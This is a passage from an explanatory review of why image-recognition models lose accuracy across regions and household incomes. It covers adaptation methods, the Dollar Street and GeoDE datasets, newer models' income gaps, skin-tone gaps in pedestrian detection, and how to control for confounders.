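Some captions describe a holiday or a camera instead of what is in the picture. *TRUST* (Litrico, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) takes its pseudo-labels from captions, as LaGTran does, but gives less weight to those from poor captions. It uses CLIP to compare each image with every caption in its training batch. The pseudo-label gets a high weight if the image matches its own caption much better than the others. Otherwise, training relies more on the image model's prediction.

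TRUST also makes the features of two images more alike when their captions are similar, and less alike when they are not. On objects, adding this step alone raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.4%, while adding the weighting alone raised it to 63.4%. Using both raised it to 66.4%.

TRUST averaged 63.2% across all of GeoNet, three percentage points above LaGTran. TRUST needs a pre-trained CLIP model and captions for the target images during training, neither of which the 2022 tests used.

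Litrico and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the source labels alone, without any target images or captions from GeoNet. It reached 55.4%, 5.2 points more than PMTrans. The comparison favours CLIP because it had already been trained on hundreds of millions of images with text. But for someone who has no captions from the target region, starting from a model like this looks more useful than adapting a weaker one.

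The GeoNet results for LaGTran and TRUST don't include a target oracle for the vision transformer, so we don't know what share of the gap either method closed. The 2023 oracles used ResNet50, so they are not a fair upper bound for a stronger network.

### Coordinates and the choice of training countries

Many photographs come with coordinates, which could help a model predict what the image is likely to show. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) turn latitude and longitude into features and combine them with the image's features. During training, the model also learns to predict the region, such as the continent, from the location features.

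They judged the method by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. For land use in satellite images, that accuracy rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to 55.8% with the method. For species recognition, it rose from 53.1% to 71.1%, probably because location is a strong clue to which species live nearby.

The evidence for everyday photographs is much weaker. The study's only set of general Flickr photographs comes entirely from the United States and is grouped into urban and rural areas. Accuracy in the worse group rose by only 1.1 points, and adding the location features without the region prediction did just as well. The method also needs labelled training images from several regions, and coordinates when the model is in use. It therefore cannot replace adaptation when the new region has no labels.

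Distances between countries can help predict, before training starts, how much accuracy a model would lose in another country. Zhang and colleagues used image features to make this prediction and found that coordinates could do almost as well. They passed the coordinates through GeoCLIP, a model that had learned to match locations with Flickr images. On GeoYFCC, the rank correlation between the resulting distance and the loss was 0.70, only 0.01 lower than for image features. GeoYFCC's images also come from Flickr, which may have helped. On GeoDE, whose images come from paid contributors, the correlation was only 0.33, though image features did hardly any better.

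The team then used the distances to choose training data for China, Brazil and the United States. With 2,000 labelled images from one, two or five other countries, choosing the countries by distance gave better accuracy than choosing them at random. For Brazil, the selected countries included neighbours such as Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal. This procedure does not adapt a model, and it requires labelled images from the selected countries. But it needs no labels from the target country and, with GeoCLIP, no photographs from there either.

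## Would higher accuracy in a new region mean that recognition works for everyone?

Most of the results so far are averages over a whole target region. "Works for everyone" can mean a higher average, a smaller difference in accuracy between regions, or acceptable accuracy for the group that the model serves worst. A method can improve one of these while making another worse.

Suppose a model scores 75% in the source region. In the target region, 80% of the photographs come from city homes, where it scores 60%, and 20% come from poor villages, where it scores 40%. Adaptation then raises accuracy in the cities to 70% but lowers it in the villages to 35%.

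| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Source region | 75% | 75% |
| Target region, average | 56% | 63% |
| Difference between regions | 19 points | 12 points |
| Poor villages | 40% | 35% |

Average accuracy in the new region could rise and the gap between regions could narrow while people in villages get worse results than before. Self-training could plausibly cause this if city homes look more like the source images, since it favours photographs that are already easy for the model. The gap can also narrow because the model gets worse in the source region.

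### Which fairness claims the 2022 study supports

Prabhu and colleagues measured only average accuracy in the target region. Their results support the claim that four standard adaptation methods closed less than half of the accuracy gap with a locally trained model. We can't tell whether adaptation narrowed the gap between regions, because the paper gives no accuracy for the source region.

The results also don't show who benefited. The researchers broke their scores down by category, but not by country or income, so the four-point gain from selective self-training may have reached the poorest homes or come entirely from richer ones. GeoYFCC-DA can't settle this, since it has no African images.

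The team acknowledges that income and demographics can make homes within one region differ more than homes in different regions, and that it did not study this. It also suggests looking at individual countries instead of continents.

### Income and region

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street without further training. They counted a photograph as correctly recognized if the right category was among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes, and the drops between regions were similar. Most other networks they tested had comparable gaps.

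It is hard to tell the two effects apart on Dollar Street, because income and region go together. Gustafson and colleagues counted the images in each combination:

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African images come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. Asia has about three times as many images as Africa, so an average over both mostly reflects Asia.

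Comparing photographs from a single country can separate the effect of income from that of country. DeVries and colleagues did this with 2,221 photographs from India, and the average accuracy of their six systems still rose with household income.

To find out what makes photographs from poor homes difficult, Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 images with three typical images of the same category. The annotators chose from 16 possible differences, such as pose, background and lighting. They marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of low-income images but only 2.0% of high-income ones. Texture differences were nearly twice as common among the images CLIP got wrong as among the images overall. In low-income homes, errors were also more common when objects were partly hidden or the lighting was dark.

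This suggested a remedy that needs no photographs from the target region. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income images marked for texture, the ordinary model was 25.2% accurate and the other 29.3%. Overall accuracy was only 0.8 points higher, so the average alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

Gustafson and colleagues also examined whether category names mean different things in different places, a question the 2022 study left open. Their annotators rejected the original label for 18.1% of the images. The team showed these images to people in several countries, and those from the photograph's region disagreed with the label about as often (49.1%) as those from elsewhere (46.8%). Regional differences in meaning therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, at least for Dollar Street.

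The labels themselves may account for a larger part of the shortfall. Among the disputed images, people rejected the label 88% of the time for toilet paper and 78% for sofas, two categories with some of the largest shortfalls in the 2022 study. Unlike a model without target labels, the target oracle could learn how Dollar Street uses such labels, so part of its advantage in these categories may have little to do with recognising objects.

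*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) regroups Dollar Street's images by what people use the objects for. It argues that generic categories hide objects that matter in a particular culture.

### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that progress on ImageNet benchmarks had coincided with a wider accuracy gap between Europe and Africa. For ResNet models, the gap averaged 14.5% on Dollar Street and 5.0% on GeoDE. Even the largest CLIP models, trained on two billion images with text, had substantial gaps.

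More recent figures are better. *DINOv3* (2025) compares three large models, which learned from images without labels, on the same test of household photographs:

| Model | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Income gap (points) | Africa (%) | Europe (%) | Regional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
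| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

Both gaps narrowed by between five and six points from SEERv2, a 2022 model, to DINOv3. Accuracy for low-income homes rose by 9.9 points, so the worst-served group benefited.

But the gap narrowed partly because high-income accuracy had less room to rise. The relative gap in errors grew slightly, since SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many errors on low-income images as on high-income ones, and DINOv3 made 3.3 times as many.

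Other models have made less progress. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained on more multilingual data than its predecessor, Google's SigLIP, which is the same general type of model as CLIP. In one size, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the largest difference between income groups fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. In other versions, that difference fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. These gaps are not comparable with DINOv3's because the two tests use different categories and scoring.

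*STAMP* (2026) compared many kinds of network on 1,600 Dollar Street images. It found that better models gained more accuracy, in absolute terms, on images from richer households than on images from poorer ones. The lowest household income in its sample was $210 a month, so it leaves out the poorest homes, where DeVries and colleagues had found the lowest accuracy.

The gap on Dollar Street has narrowed for some models but remains large. On GeoDE, a newer test with photographs from six regions, CLIP averaged 82.8% in 2023, with 85.8% for Europe and 78.7% for Africa, and the best SigLIP 2 model averaged 95.7% in 2025. GeoDE may be easier than Dollar Street because of how its photographs were taken.

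### Collecting more representative photographs

The main alternative to adaptation is to collect labelled images from the places that training data leaves out. The newest collections still largely lack such images. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in the English captions of three large training sets. Across 20 common things such as houses and flags, 48.0% of the images with an identifiable country came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries supplied 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. A country's share of the images correlated with its GDP at 0.82.

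Using captions in more languages would help a little. South America made up 26.4% of the Spanish captions in one of the sets. But Basu and colleagues also found that the number of images from a country was only moderately related to how varied those images were.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to take new photographs for *GeoDE*. More than 4,500 contributors in Africa, the Americas, Europe and three parts of Asia supplied 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, with roughly equal numbers from each region. At $1.08 per image, including quality checks but not the researchers' time, the whole set cost about $67,000.

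To measure the benefit, the team trained the final layer of a ResNet50 on 38,353 ImageNet images. They then replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE images, which had cost about $32,000, and retrained the layer. On separate GeoDE images, the model improved by all three meanings of "works for everyone". Average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, the difference between the best and worst regions halved from 7.2 to 3.6 points, and accuracy in the worst region rose from 62.7% (Africa) to 86.4% (East Asia).

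However, much of this gain probably has nothing to do with geography. The training and test images came from the same project, which gave contributors the same instructions. Accuracy on European images rose by 20.1 points, almost as much as the 24.0 points for African ones, even though ImageNet already has many European images.

Dollar Street provides a more independent test. On 13 categories that the two collections share, the GeoDE images raised accuracy from 60% to 69%. Recognition of light fixtures improved from 36% to 63%, but recognition of dustbins fell from 76% to 68%. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not break these results down by income, so it is unclear how much accuracy improved for the poorest households. Selective self-training raised accuracy on Dollar Street by four points without new labels, but that test used different categories and training data, so the two gains are not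 directly comparable.

Photographs from the setting where a model will be used help it much more than photographs from a similar setting. In another test on Dollar Street, a model needed 3,000 GeoDE images to match one trained on 250 Dollar Street images. At GeoDE's price per image, the larger set would cost $3,240 and the smaller one $270.

GeoDE also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Its instructions asked for well-lit photographs with the object clearly visible and filling at least a quarter of the picture. Gustafson and colleagues linked dark lighting and partly hidden objects, among other factors, to errors in low-income homes. Contributors also needed a phone with the company's app, which probably excluded many of the poorest people. A high score on GeoDE is therefore weak evidence that a model works in low-income homes.

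### Skin tone and pedestrian detection

Hoffman had already studied unequal accuracy in pedestrian detection, where errors can be dangerous. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) asked whether detection systems work equally well for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. They used images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes, and sorted pedestrians into two groups using a standard scale of skin types. They included only people who appeared large enough in the image to classify, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

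The researchers scored eight detection models by average precision, which is high when a model finds most of the people and raises few false alarms. A detection counts only if the model's box overlaps enough with the correct one. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. When it was 75%, the scores fell to 67.1 and 55.9. The models found both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people.

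The team then looked for other explanations for the gap. Removing partly hidden people raised both scores but slightly widened the gap, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. A separate model trained on BDD100K also had a gap in daytime images alone. At night the darker-skinned group scored higher, but that group had only 15 people.

Giving errors on darker-skinned people three times the usual weight in training raised scores for both groups. At the stricter overlap, scores rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only about one point.

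The size of the gap is very uncertain because the test included so few people. The researchers estimate that a single model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by as much as 17 points. Using eight models does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they were all tested on the same 100 people. The team would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of five points.

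### What a fair comparison between regions would need

A difference in accuracy between groups can come from the conditions in which the photographs were taken. In *ICON²*, Sudhakar, Prabhu, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check for such confounders. They divided BDD100K images from New York City into three groups by the median income of the neighbourhood.

Across eight kinds of object, the model did slightly better in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones, with an average precision of 38.4 compared with 35.4. It did worse on cars in poor neighbourhoods, scoring 48.7 compared with 53.2 in rich ones. Cars more often appeared small in the images from poorer areas, and small objects are harder to detect.

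The method first predicts each group's score from its mix of conditions alone, much like the earlier example with brooms and vacuum cleaners:

predicted score for a group = sum over conditions of (share of the group's objects in that condition × overall score in that condition)

If the predictions differ a lot between income groups, the condition is a likely confounder. The researchers then compare the groups within each condition, for example small cars with small cars. For cars and trucks, controlling for size removed about half of the variation between income groups. For pedestrians, the most likely confounder was whether they were partly hidden, but controlling for it removed less than 10% of the variation.

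Sudhakar and colleagues warn that a comparison without such controls can lead to the wrong remedy. If cars in poor areas are harder to detect because they look small, a model that handles small objects better may help more than extra images from those areas. Their method is limited because it considers one condition at a time, needs labels for each condition, and finds correlations rather than causes. Explaining a gap also doesn't make it harmless, since a family with a dark kitchen still gets wrong answers.

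The first step of the method is easy to apply to Dollar Street. Suppose DINOv3's accuracy depended only on income, at 69.6% for low, 85.7% for medium and 90.9% for high. With the mix of incomes that Gustafson and colleagues counted in each region, it would score 77.2% in Africa and 88.3% in Europe. That gap of 11.2 points is about four fifths of the actual 14.0. If accuracy instead depended only on region, the gap between low and high incomes would be 6.6 points, less than a third of the actual 21.3.

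This calculation is rough, because the accuracy for low incomes already reflects mostly African homes, but it suggests that income matters more than region on this test. If so, splitting the world by continent, as the 2022 benchmarks do, may hide much of the problem. A benchmark with richer homes in every region as the source and poorer homes in every region as the target would test adaptation where accuracy is lowest.

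A fuller study would compare homes with similar incomes in different regions, and then photographs with similar lighting and equally visible objects. Dollar Street has enough images to compare medium-income homes in Africa and Europe, with 1,443 from each region. It can't support the same comparison for poor homes because it has no images of poor homes in Europe.
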